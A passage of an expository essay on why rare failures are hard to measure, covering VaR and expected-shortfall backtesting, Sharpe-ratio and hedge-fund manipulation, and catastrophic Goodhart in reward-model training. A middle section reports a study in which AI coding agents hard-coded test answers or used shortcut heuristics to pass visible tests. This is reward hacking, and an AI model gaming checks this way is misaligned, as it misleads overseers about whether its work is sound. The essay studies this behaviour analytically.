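| 50 years | 0.91–1.11 | 0.84–1.31 | 0.94–1.07 | 0.92–1.10 |

With 300 days of data and the heavier tail, a bank that calculates an expected shortfall (ES) of $10 million could have a true ES from $2.9 million to $24 million. Danielsson and Zhou found a similar pattern when they simulated Pareto losses and when they used a model in which volatile days cluster. These conditions all make estimation easier, because the simulated process never changes.

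VaR was the more precise measure in every row. Danielsson and Zhou also derive this result for large samples. If k is the number of days in the tail, the variance of the relative error is about 1/(kα²) for VaR and 2(α − 1)/(kα²(α − 2)) for ES, if α is above 2. At the same tail probability, the ES variance is therefore more than twice the VaR variance, and four times as large at α = 3. Bank regulation compares a 1% VaR with a 2.5% ES, which averages over more days. That narrows the gap, but ES remains less precise whenever α is below 6. Danielsson and Zhou's estimates of α for US stocks averaged 3.31, and all were below 6.

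An earlier version, *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2015), also gives the average errors. At 300 days and α = 2.5, the VaR estimates averaged 11% too high. The 2.5% ES estimates averaged 1% too high, which seems to contradict García-Risueño. Rounding probably explains the difference, because 2.5% of 300 is 7.5, and averaging only the seven worst days measures a slightly more extreme tail. For Pareto losses with the same α, this would turn a 2% underestimate into a 1% overestimate.

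### The case for expected shortfall

Danielsson and Zhou conclude that there is little reason to choose ES for most practical purposes, though they accept that it is harder to manipulate. When losses follow a power law, ES is approximately α/(α − 1) times the VaR at the same level, so a bank could estimate VaR and multiply it by that factor. They also suggest estimating the 10% ES, for which there are more data, and multiplying it by 1.5 to get the 1% VaR. At 300 days and α = 2.5, this narrows the 99% range from 0.61–2.46 to 0.63–1.65, but the estimates average 7% too low.

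That argument holds only if the moderate and extreme losses belong to the same smooth tail. The strategy makes its usual gain in 99.99% of uses, so its true 1% VaR is −1. This VaR is easy to estimate because it leaves out the rare loss that makes the strategy a bad one, but no positive multiplier can turn it into an ES of 199.

VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 0.8% chance of losing 100. Each loan has a 1% VaR of zero because its chance of loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.6%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. The ES is 80 for each loan and about 101 for the pair, less than the sum of the two. Dimitriadis and Bayer (2019), in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, say regulators moved from VaR to ES partly because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold and can fail to reward diversification.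 ES describes tail risk better because it includes the size of losses beyond the threshold, but a short record contains few such losses, so ES is harder to estimate from it than VaR.

### Testing the forecasts

A bank that reports a 1% VaR each day should lose more than that amount on about 1% of days. Days on which it does are called exceedances, or exceptions. The standard test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. For x exceedances in T days and a stated probability p, it compares the likelihood of the count under p with its likelihood under the observed rate x/T:

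LR = −2 ln{[(1 − p)^(T−x) pˣ] / [(1 − x/T)^(T−x) (x/T)ˣ]}.

If the model is accurate, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples. For 250 days and p = 1%, six exceedances give an LR of 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so the test rejects the model at seven. It also rejects a model with no exceedances (LR = 5.03) as too cautious. A bank whose true exceedance rate is 2%, double what it reports, will pass about three times in four. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warned that tests with so little power can often classify inaccurate models as acceptable.

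Bank supervisors use a simpler count of exceptions over 250 days. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the amber zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. The multiplier on the bank's capital requirement rises in steps from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists the error rates, from which the chance of landing in each zone can be calculated.

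| True exceedance rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee says it uses three zones because no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. If an accurate model lands in amber by bad luck, the bank must hold some extra capital but can keep using the model. The larger weakness is that the zones depend on the number of exceptions, not their size. A bank that ran the losing strategy once a day and reported its correct VaR would have a 97.5% chance of no exceptions in a year. Even if the loss of 20,000 occurred, that single exception would leave the bank in the green zone. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that heavier tails also let a bank under-report VaR by more without leaving that zone, so a bank can deliberately choose positions with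 such tails.

Supervisors still backtest VaR although the capital rules now use ES, partly because ES is harder to check. Each day's loss either exceeds the VaR or doesn't, so the tester only has to count the days when it does. Dimitriadis and Bayer explain that ES has no equivalent daily yes-or-no outcome. Their test fits a regression that predicts the tail average from the bank's ES forecasts, and checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.

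A more recent method, e-backtesting, works like a series of bets against the bank. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and each day stakes a fraction λ of it, so the capital is multiplied by 1 − λ + λe. If z is the VaR forecast, r the ES forecast, L the day's loss and a the tail probability,

e = max(L − z, 0) / [a(r − z)].

When the VaR forecast is right and the ES forecast is not too low, e averages at most 1, so the tester can't expect to make money. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, even if the tester checks the result every day and stops whenever they like. Being able to stop at any time is an advantage over tests that fix the number of days in advance.

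E-backtesting still needs a lot of data. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, simulated Student-t losses with α = 5 and counted the days needed for an 80% chance of detecting a bad forecast at the 1% level. They recommend a lower threshold of 3.5, which wrongly rejected correct forecasts in 3% to 4% of their simulated runs of 1,000 days. If a bank reported half the true VaR and ES, 100 days were enough. If it reported 80% of them, the test needed 1,371 days, and at 90% it needed more than 6,000, or about 24 years of trading. If the bank reported the correct VaR but halved the gap between VaR and ES, making the ES about 12% too low, the test needed 4,406 days.

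The formula for e gives zero on any day when the loss stays below the VaR forecast, whatever the ES forecast was. Only days when the loss exceeds the VaR forecast provide evidence about the size of extreme losses, and a correct 1% VaR forecast produces two or three of them a year. At the 0.1% level, Oestmann and Dickhaus would expect six in 6,000 days.

### When losses come together

Most of these calculations treat days as independent, but large losses often come in groups. Suppose the strategy's large losses come in runs of ten consecutive uses, and the runs are ten times rarer than the single losses were. The true mean is still about −1, but the chance that a backtest of 1,000 uses contains no large loss rises from 90% to 99%. The relevant sample size is closer to the number of separate crises than to the number of days.

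Analysts can also create dependence themselves by using overlapping windows. A bank estimating ten-day VaR may calculate the loss for every ten-day window in its records, so one terrible day appears in ten windows. Danielsson and Zhou's earlier paper shows that overlapping windows of H days multiply the variance of the VaR and ES estimates by H. So a thousand overlapping ten-day losses give estimates about as precise as 100 independent ones would. In their simulations with two years of data and α = 3, the 99% range for the ten-day VaR was 0.56 to 3.65. Estimating the one-day VaR and multiplying by √10 gave a narrower range of 0.75 to 1.84, but those estimates averaged 12% too high.

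Clustering also weakens tests of the forecasts, because Kupiec's test gives the same result for six exceedances in one week as for six spread over a year. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated losses whose standard deviation rose and fell between 0 and 1 every 500 days, while the forecaster assumed a constant 0.8. The forecast was too low on about 41% of days and too high on the rest. Within 1,000 days, the ordinary e-backtest's measure of evidence against the forecast exceeded the threshold of 3.5 in 36% of runs. A version that set its bets using only the last 50 days exceeded it in 65%, because earlier calm periods did not affect its bets.

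Markets can also change permanently. Suppose that after 800 clean uses the probability of the large loss rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, and the backtest ends 200 uses later. There is still an 82% chance that those last 200 uses are all clean. If they are, an analyst who counts all 1,000 uses gets an upper bound of 0.3% on the loss rate. But only the last 200 are evidence about the current rate, and they give a bound of 1.5%. García-Risueño points out that a short record misses extreme losses, while a long one contains returns from conditions that may no longer apply.

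### What resampling can't add

The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty when data are scarce, draws many new samples from the original one, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. It treats the sample as if it were the population, so an event missing from the sample has zero probability in every resample. If the strategy's backtest contained no losses, every resample will have a mean of +1, however many are drawn. If it contained one loss, 37% of the resamples would omit it, and a 95% bootstrap interval would run from −59 to +1, which includes the true mean. But nine in ten backtests contain no losses, so the nominal 95% interval includes the true mean in fewer than 10% of backtests.

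The same limit affects Danielsson and Zhou's results for real stocks. They resampled returns from 1926 to 2014 in blocks of consecutive days, which keeps short clusters of losses intact. For 300 days, the 99% range was 0.65 to 1.49 for the 1% VaR and 0.63 to 1.28 for the ES. The upper end for ES is far below the 1.82 they found in simulations with α = 5, although the stocks had heavier tails on average. This must be partly because a resampled ES can never exceed the worst loss in the original 300 days, even when days are drawn in blocks. That cap may also explain why ES looked more precise than VaR in the shortest stock samples, contrary to their simulations.

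Resampling is more useful for questions about ordinary performance. A conventional backtest follows a single historical path. In *The bias of IID resampled backtests for rolling-window mean-variance portfolios*, Paskaramoorthy, van Zyl and Gebbie (2025) estimate that an analyst needs about 400 months of data for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between two strategies' annual Sharpe ratios (average return divided by its standard deviation). Shuffling the months provides more paths but breaks the link between the data used to set a portfolio and the returns that follow. They found that the resulting bias was often a fraction of the backtest's ordinary noise. However, their analysis assumes a stable process with normally distributed shocks, so it supports using shuffling to compare typical returns but not to estimate rare losses.

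## How optimising a measured score can hide rare failures

The losing strategy in the previous section looked profitable because most backtests were too short to include its large loss. A longer backtest would eventually have included it. Optimisation adds a different problem, because someone working to improve a score may remove only the failures it measures, or move losses to where it doesn't measure them. The score then improves more than the system does, and sometimes the system gets worse.

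### Removing the failures a test detects

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant recommends an overdose of one medicine in 1 of 1,000 uses and a dangerous combination of two medicines in another 1 of 1,000. An automated judge detects 95% of the overdoses but only 5% of the combinations. The developers train the assistant on the judge's verdicts, which makes overdoses 100 times rarer but doesn't change the rate of dangerous combinations. The table gives the rates per 100,000 uses.

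| Failure mode | True rate before | True rate after | Measured rate before | Measured rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 100 | 1 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Dangerous combination | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 101 | 100 | 5.95 |

The measured rate falls about 17-fold, but the true rate falls only by half.

Correcting for missed failures doesn't solve this if the developers use the judge's sensitivity from before training. The judge then detected half of all failures, so doubling the measured rate would have given the true rate. After training, doubling it gives 12 per 100,000, when the true rate is 101. The judge is the same, but it now detects only 6% of failures because nearly all the remaining failures are the kind it misses. If it flagged nothing in 3,000 uses, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 0.2% using the old sensitivity and 1.7% using the new one. The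 developers would have to measure the sensitivity again after each round of training, using failures of the newly trained assistant, which are hard to find.

The example assumes that the judge detects one failure mode much better than the other, that training acts only on what the judge detects, and that the repair doesn't carry over to the other failure mode. The last assumption is the easiest to dispute, because a repair can also reduce undetected failures. But training could instead replace one failure with the other. If a dangerous combination replaced every overdose that training prevented, the true rate would stay at 200 per 100,000 and the measured rate would still fall ninefold.

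Some evidence of unequal detection comes from programming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave 154 hard programming problems to the AI coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Gemini CLI (Google). Each agent could see and run most of the test cases for a problem. The researchers held back a random 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents. They sorted misbehaviour into three types. A hard-coded solution contains or looks up the answers to particular test cases. A heuristic solution uses a rule that works for many inputs but not all, such as returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. The third type is changing the testing procedure, for which the researchers also ran a separate check on the test files.

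On the 145 problems with sound test cases, Codex and Claude Code each produced one hard-coded solution that passed all the visible tests but failed the held-out tests. Claude Code also produced six heuristic solutions that passed the visible tests, three of which also passed the held-out tests. The held-out cases came from the same pool as the visible ones, so a rule that exploited a gap in the pool could pass both.

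These counts are far too small to measure a difference in sensitivity. The 95% intervals for the detection rate are 16% to 100% for hard-coded solutions (two of two detected) and 12% to 88% for heuristic ones (three of six). Gabor and colleagues also did not train any agent against the held-out tests, so their results are relevant only to the first premise of the example, not to what training does afterwards.

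OpenAI's GPT-5 did better as a judge that read the code. On the sound problems, it wrongly flagged one solution and had no known misses. Across all the problems, it missed two of 12 cases of reward hacking, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 44%. Even this bound may be too low, because the researchers read every solution that a judge or test flagged but only spot-checked the others. They probably would not have counted a shortcut that every automated check missed.

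Gabor and colleagues also found that newer reasoning models from Anthropic hacked the tests less often than older ones. They could not rule out that the behaviour had moved to problems harder than those in their fixed set.

### Meeting a limit on the probability of loss

A judge with perfect sensitivity would have prevented the distortion in the pharmacy example. In finance, a similar problem can arise even when everyone measures the score exactly, because a score such as value at risk (VaR) does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold.

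Suppose an investor with 100 would lose 15 in a slump and 40 in a crash, each with a probability of 1%. A rule caps the probability of losing more than 10 at 1%, so the investor has to insure against one of the two events. Insurance that pays 1 costs 0.015 for a slump and 0.03 for a crash, because people will pay more for money in a crash. Reducing the slump loss to 10 takes 5 units of insurance and costs 0.075. Reducing the crash loss to 10 takes 30 units and costs 0.90, twelve times as much, so the investor insures against the slump.

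If the investor raises the 0.075 by selling 2.5 units of crash insurance to someone else, the crash loss grows from 40 to 42.5. The investor now meets the rule but would lose more in a crash than before the rule existed.

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, proved a general version of this. Their investor maximises the expected utility of final wealth W, subject to a VaR limit:

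P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α,

where F is a floor and α is the permitted probability of ending below it. The market is complete, which means that the investor can buy or sell a payout in any possible state of the world. Let ξ be the price of a payout of 1 in a given state, divided by the state's probability. In the example, ξ is 1.5 in the slump and 3 in the crash.

The best plan divides the states into three groups according to ξ. In good states, where ξ is low, the investor behaves much like one with no VaR limit. In moderately bad states, the investor buys enough insurance to finish exactly at F. In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor buys no insurance. These are the most expensive states to insure, whatever the investor's wealth or tastes. Paying for insurance in the middle group leaves less wealth in the other two, so the investor ends up poorer in the worst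 states than an investor with no VaR limit would.

Basak and Shapiro proved that, under a standard form of risk aversion and in a steady market, expected extreme losses are at least as large with the limit as without it. They also found that near the deadline, when it is unclear whether the investor will finish above the floor, the investor may hold more shares than an unconstrained investor would, hoping to reach it.

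The effect was modest in the calculated cases, with losses in the worst states 1% to 10% larger under the VaR limit than without it. The investor in these cases is risk-averse and bears the losses personally, and so has a reason to avoid making them much larger. A trader who bore only part of the losses would have less reason to limit their size, and the VaR limit would not give the trader a reason to do so.

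They propose limiting the expected size of losses below the floor, weighted by ξ, rather than only their probability. Under such a limit, the investor partly insures against the worst states and has more wealth in them than an unconstrained investor. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and a 5% VaR probability, losses in the worst states were 1.92 times as large under the VaR limit as under a limit that capped expected loss at 1% of initial wealth. In the other cases they calculated, the ratio ranged from about 1 to 16. But limiting expected loss requires estimating how bad the worst states are, which is harder to do from a short record than estimating VaR. Their model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the investor knows all the probabilities.

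### Raising return per unit of volatility

Investors often rank funds by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Unlike VaR, it depends on every return. However, unusually large gains count as risk, so a fund can improve its ratio by giving up its best results. A fund that earns 5% above the risk-free rate in half of all years and 25% in the other half has an average of 15%, a standard deviation of 10% and a ratio of 1.5. If it gave away everything above 15%, its average would fall to 10% but its ratio would rise to 2.

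Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, show that the Sharpe ratio can heavily penalise large gains. They imagined an analyst who could always tell which companies in an industry would do better than the others. From 1981 to 1999, this analyst's portfolio, spread equally across industries, would have returned at least 46% every year and 64% on average. Its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26, because some years were so much better than others.

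They then derived the portfolio with the highest possible Sharpe ratio. If p is a state's true probability and q is the market's price for a payout of 1 in that state, ignoring interest, the portfolio's return in that state above the risk-free rate is

x = m + g(1 − q/p),

where m is the portfolio's average excess return and g is a positive constant. The return falls in a straight line as insurance becomes more expensive relative to the probability of needing it. In the invented example, q/p is 1.5 in the slump and 3 in the crash, so the portfolio falls short of its average by four times as much in the crash. It does worst in the states that Basak and Shapiro's investor leaves uninsured.

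When share prices follow the standard lognormal model, the return distribution that maximises the Sharpe ratio has a truncated right tail and a fat left tail. A manager with no forecasting skill can get close to it by selling call options, which pay their holders if a price rises above a stated level, and put options, which pay if it falls below one. For a share index with an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a risk-free rate of 5%, the optimal portfolio raises the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.631 to 0.748, but skewness, which is negative when the left tail is longer, falls from 0.46 to −2.66.

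Two of their results limit the claim. The improvement depends on how often investors measure returns. With monthly returns, the Sharpe ratio rises only from 0.192 to 0.194. The fat left tail depends on prices. If prices follow a log-Laplace distribution instead, q/p stops rising beyond a certain point, and the best portfolio has neither tail. Maximising the Sharpe ratio therefore produces severe crashes only if the price of insurance against an outcome, relative to the outcome's true probability, keeps rising as outcomes get worse.

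All these figures are true Sharpe ratios, which include the crashes. The ratio measured over a short record can be much higher. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes a manager who sells a single option that is unlikely to pay out and keeps the rest of the fund in risk-free assets. If the option expires worthless, the fund has a positive excess return, a standard deviation of zero and an infinite Sharpe ratio.

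### Matching a skilled manager's record

If a manager with no skill can improve a performance measure, investors might prefer to look at the returns themselves. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proved that this doesn't solve the problem. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds, and many show investors audited gains and losses without explaining how they made them. Suppose a skilled manager multiplies the return on some benchmark, such as government bonds, by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second and so on, where each x is at least 1. An unskilled manager can produce exactly the same series with a probability of at least

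(1/x₁) × (1/x₂) × … × (1/x_T).

The proof shows how to construct such a strategy. Suppose the fund has $100 million and the manager wants to beat the bond by 4%, so x is 1.04. The manager chooses an option that pays $1 if a share index falls below a stated level by a certain day, and sets the level so that the option costs 1 − 1/1.04, or about 3.85 cents. Selling 104 million of these options raises $4 million, so the fund now holds $104 million, exactly enough to pay all the buyers. If the index stays above the level, the fund keeps the money and beats the bond by 4%. If the index falls below it, the fund pays everything it has to the buyers.

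Shares return more than bonds on average, so the options cost at least as much as their average payout. The probability of a crash is therefore at most 3.85%, and the fund survives the year with a probability of at least 1/1.04. The probability that it beats the bond by 4% every year for five years is at least 1/1.04⁵, or 82%.

Such a record is weak evidence of skill. The mimic is at least 82% as likely to produce it as a manager who is certain to earn the 4%, so five good years multiply the odds in favour of skill by at most 1.22. It would take at least 77 years for the mimic's chance of survival to fall to 5%, or at least 32 years if the claimed advantage were 10% a year.

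Foster and Young calculate that an unskilled manager who mimics a skilled one can expect to collect more than $40 million in fees over ten years on a $100 million fund claiming 10% a year, although the fund has only about a 39% chance of lasting that long. The calculation assumes a common fee of 2% of assets and 20% of excess returns. *Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007), a newspaper-style account, describes an imaginary manager called Oz who sells options on an event with a 10% annual probability. Oz has a 59% chance of going five years without the event occurring.

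The financial economist Andrew Lo tested a similar strategy on real prices. *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds* (Chan, Getmansky and colleagues, 2005) describes his hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, which sold put options on the S&P 500 index each month from January 1992 to December 1999. The options expired within three months and paid out if the index fell more than about 7%.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Lo's fund | S&P 500 |
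|---|---|---|
| Final value of $1 | $27.21 | $3.67 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |

(Chan and colleagues list the final values as total returns of 2,721.3% and 367.1%, but their monthly figures show that these percentages include the original dollar.)

In August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, the fund lost 32% while the index lost 14%. This was a warning, but the fund then gained 27% in October and 23% in November and finished the year up 87%, so an investor looking only at annual returns would have missed it. The economics blog Econbrowser points out that a fund that keeps reinvesting in this strategy will eventually meet a fall large enough to wipe out its capital.

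Selling insurance against disasters can still be a sound business. Chan and colleagues compare the fund with catastrophe reinsurers, which take the same kind of risk but know the probabilities and sizes of the possible losses and hold enough reserves to cover them. The objection to Lo's fund is that its investors would mistake its income for a sign of skill and hold no reserves against the losses.

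### Does this require intent, or options?

Foster and Young consider the manager's honesty unimportant, although words such as "mimic" and "manipulation" suggest dishonesty. A manager who sells disaster insurance in the sincere belief that the market overprices it has the same returns, and the same chance of ruin, as one who sells it to collect fees. Investors can also produce the pattern by moving their money to the funds with the best recent records, even if no manager changes strategy. The first mechanism doesn't need intent either, since the pharmacy's developers only fixed the problems their judge showed them.

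A stronger objection is that the financial results come from markets where people can buy and sell almost any payout. Basak and Shapiro's proof assumes a complete market, which no real market is. The other results don't require one. Goetzmann and colleagues found that selling a single type of call option gave 86% of the possible improvement in the Sharpe ratio in their example. Foster and Young need one suitable option per period, and they mention credit default swaps (insurance against a borrower's default) and bets on interest rates as common ways to get frequent gains and rare large losses.

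A manager may be able to reproduce the sale of put options by trading only shares. Chan and colleagues describe a second hypothetical fund that does this, buying more of a stock as its price falls and selling as it recovers. When the price of one stock dropped from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. The fund then loses heavily if the price keeps falling.

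These proofs apply only if the manager can trade a large loss in rare cases for a small gain in common ones. Removing detected failures can hide rare ones without such a trade, but this assumes that repairing detected failures doesn't also fix undetected ones.

### Do real hedge funds show the pattern?

Foster and Young cite a 2004 study by Agarwal and Naik, which found that many share-based hedge funds had returns resembling those from selling put options on the S&P 500. They add that this doesn't prove the managers were deliberately pursuing such strategies. Goetzmann and colleagues report that merger arbitrage, a common strategy of betting that announced takeovers will be completed, also has returns like those from selling options.

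Goetzmann and colleagues also describe Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that in 1998 boasted of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". According to a *Wall Street Journal* account they cite, part of its success appears to have come from selling put options on US share indexes. Its manager reportedly said the fund could lose money only if the stocks its options were tied to fell by more than 30%. Goetzmann and colleagues put the loss to one investor, the Art Institute of Chicago, at nearly $43 million.

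Estimating how many funds have hidden tail risk is harder. Rácz reports a 2010 study by Brown and colleagues that used a "doubt ratio", approximately 1 + 2m/s², where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a fund's excess returns. A very high value means the returns are suspiciously smooth for their size. Of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had a ratio significantly above 150, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of these.

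The resulting 2% is a poor estimate of the share of funds at risk of a crash. A fund can have a high doubt ratio because its manager spreads reported losses over several months, which is a different problem. The ratio can also miss funds that do sell disaster insurance. Lo's fund had an average monthly return of 3.7% and a standard deviation of 5.8%, so even without deducting the risk-free rate, its ratio was only about 23.

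### Measures that are harder to manipulate

One response is to replace the Sharpe ratio. Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, show that under certain conditions a measure exists that managers cannot manipulate. A manager with no special information can't expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark, while a manager with useful information can. Rácz gives the formula:

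Θ = ln[(1/T) Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1−ρ)] / [(1 − ρ)Δt],

where rₜ is the fund's return in period t, fₜ is the risk-free rate, T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each in years and ρ is the investor's aversion to risk, usually set between 2 and 4. When ρ is above 1, a large loss makes its own term in the sum very large and lowers the score sharply.

Suppose a fund beats the risk-free asset by 10% in nine years and falls 50% short of it in the tenth. Its average excess return is 4% and its Sharpe ratio is 0.22, but with ρ = 3 its manipulation-proof score is −6.7% a year. A fund with a steady 4% excess return would score 3.9%. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* finds that the score penalises tail risk. Because the score depends on the size of the loss and not on the manager's motives, it also penalises managers who took that risk without meaning to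 manipulate anything.

But the formula uses only past returns. Without its bad year, the same fund would score 9.5%. Foster and Young's mimic gets the same score as the skilled manager until it crashes, and minus infinity afterwards. The measure is manipulation-proof in the sense that the mimic gains nothing on average from the strategy. Yet after five years at 4%, at least 82% of mimics still have the skilled manager's score. Even with the losses of 1998 included, the score would not have revealed the risk in Lo's fund. With ρ = 3, the simplified version of the formula that Rácz quotes puts the fund's score about 25 percentage points a year above that of the S&P 500.

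### Contracts and disclosure

Investors could also try to pay managers in a way that makes the strategy unattractive. Foster and Young examined four proposals.

A high-water mark allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. If the mimic's fund holds safe bonds, it grows every year until it collapses, so this rule never blocks the mimic's bonus.

Delaying the bonus until the end makes the manager share more of the risk. If a $100 million fund claims to beat a 5% bond by 10% a year and survives for ten years, the manager receives a bonus of $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this the expected bonus, but the fund has a 61% chance of crashing, so the expected bonus is $16.7 million. That is still a large payment for no skill, and the manager also collects annual management fees.

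Requiring managers to keep their own money in the fund doesn't deter those who are indifferent to risk, because the strategy doesn't change the expected value of that money. A risk-averse manager might refuse the gamble, but Foster and Young argue that they could spread the risk over several funds with independent strategies, or trade elsewhere to offset losses on their own stake.

Any penalty large enough to deter the mimic also deters the skilled manager. Suppose a manager must deposit an amount d and loses it if the fund crashes. Let X be the total multiple by which the skilled manager beats the benchmark, and let b be the fee for doing so. The skilled manager could have invested d privately and gained an extra d(X − 1), and therefore accepts the contract only if b > d(X − 1). The mimic earns b with probability 1/X and loses d otherwise, and therefore accepts only if b/X > d(1 − 1/X).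 Multiplying both sides by X gives b > d(X − 1), which is the same condition.

This last result assumes that the deposit could have earned the skilled manager's full return elsewhere. If the manager's method works only for a limited amount of money, the deposit costs less, and a penalty may separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Without some such difference, the problem remains. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) accept that some performance measures cannot be manipulated. They contrast these measures with fee contracts, because a score can fall to minus infinity after a total loss but no contract can collect an infinite penalty.

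Disclosing a fund's positions provides information that its returns do not. A list of positions would reveal the risk in the first of Lo's funds because it would include the put options. It would probably not reveal the risk in the second, whose weekly reports would show only changing holdings in 500 ordinary stocks. Chan and colleagues conclude that investors can see every position and still miss the risk. To find it, they would have to work out how the fund's trading would respond to a falling market.

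In *Hedge Fund Wizards*, Foster and Young propose that funds register when they start, report their returns regularly and tell investors how much they could lose. They also suggest that managers could guarantee a maximum loss. Regular reports of returns would do little to expose Oz before the crash. A statement of possible losses would do much more, because Oz holds $110 million in government bills and would owe $110 million if the event occurred. An investor who saw both figures would know that the event would wipe out the fund.

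## When errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed

The fund managers in the previous section got high scores by accepting a small chance of disaster, which they could do only because that trade-off was available in the market. Training a language model can create a similar trade-off if the training score is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. The tail of those errors largely determines how bad the result can be.

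### True value plus error

The proxy score of an output can be written as

U = V + X,

where V is the output's true value and X is the error in the score. Goodhart's law then has a simple explanation. A developer who picks outputs with a high U gets some with a high V and some with a high X, and the mix depends on which of the two is more likely to be extreme.

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, and V has a standard normal distribution. If X has the same distribution, outputs that score at least 20 have an average true value of about 10, and those that score at least 100 have an average of about 50, so half of any gain in the score is a gain in true value. If X is instead heavy-tailed and exceeds any level x above 1 with probability 1/x³, the averages fall to only 0.15 for outputs that score at least 20 and 0.03 for those that score at least 100. An error above 100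 has a probability of one in a million, and a true value of even 10 is far rarer. Nearly all of a very high score is therefore error, and the selected outputs are about as good as outputs picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results for independent V and X in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the tail of X is heavy enough compared with that of V, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises, so extreme optimisation ends up no better than none. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the tail of X falls faster than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

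### Training against a reward model

Selecting outputs above a threshold is a simplified picture of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They maximise

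E[U] − β × D(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one and β sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call π and π₀ policies, meaning rules that give each possible output a probability. D is the KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence of the trained model from the original model is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each output's probability. If training removes half of the original outputs and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

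### A high score from rare outputs

The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target score and any positive limit on the KL divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The proof constructs the policy from a high threshold t and a constant c. It raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t and slightly lowers the probability of all other outputs. Outputs above t then have total probability c/t and each score more than t, so they add at least c to the average score. The divergence is roughly c/t multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

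For example, let the original model's score exceed t with probability 1/t³, and let c be 10. Every policy in this table raises the average score by about 15, because outputs above t score 1.5t on average.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, original model | Probability above t, new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |
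| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 |

With a light tail, raising t in the same construction does not shrink the divergence toward zero. If the original score exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the new policy gains about 10 points, but its divergence approaches 10 as t rises. No policy with that gain has a divergence below 7.6. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for any light-tailed score, a divergence close to zero allows only a small rise in the average.

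The second theorem also implies that if V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence can't have a much higher average V than the original model, however high its score, though it could have a lower one. The first theorem applies to harm as well as to scores, so if the harm from the original model's outputs is heavy-tailed, some policy with a tiny divergence causes arbitrarily large average harm. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but gives no reason to expect training to find it.

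Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the best policy rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty. In the example with two normal distributions, the best policy raises V by 1/β at a divergence of 1/β². Reducing β from 1 to 0.1 increases the gain in true value from 1 to 10 and the divergence from 1 to 100.

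### What a test could detect

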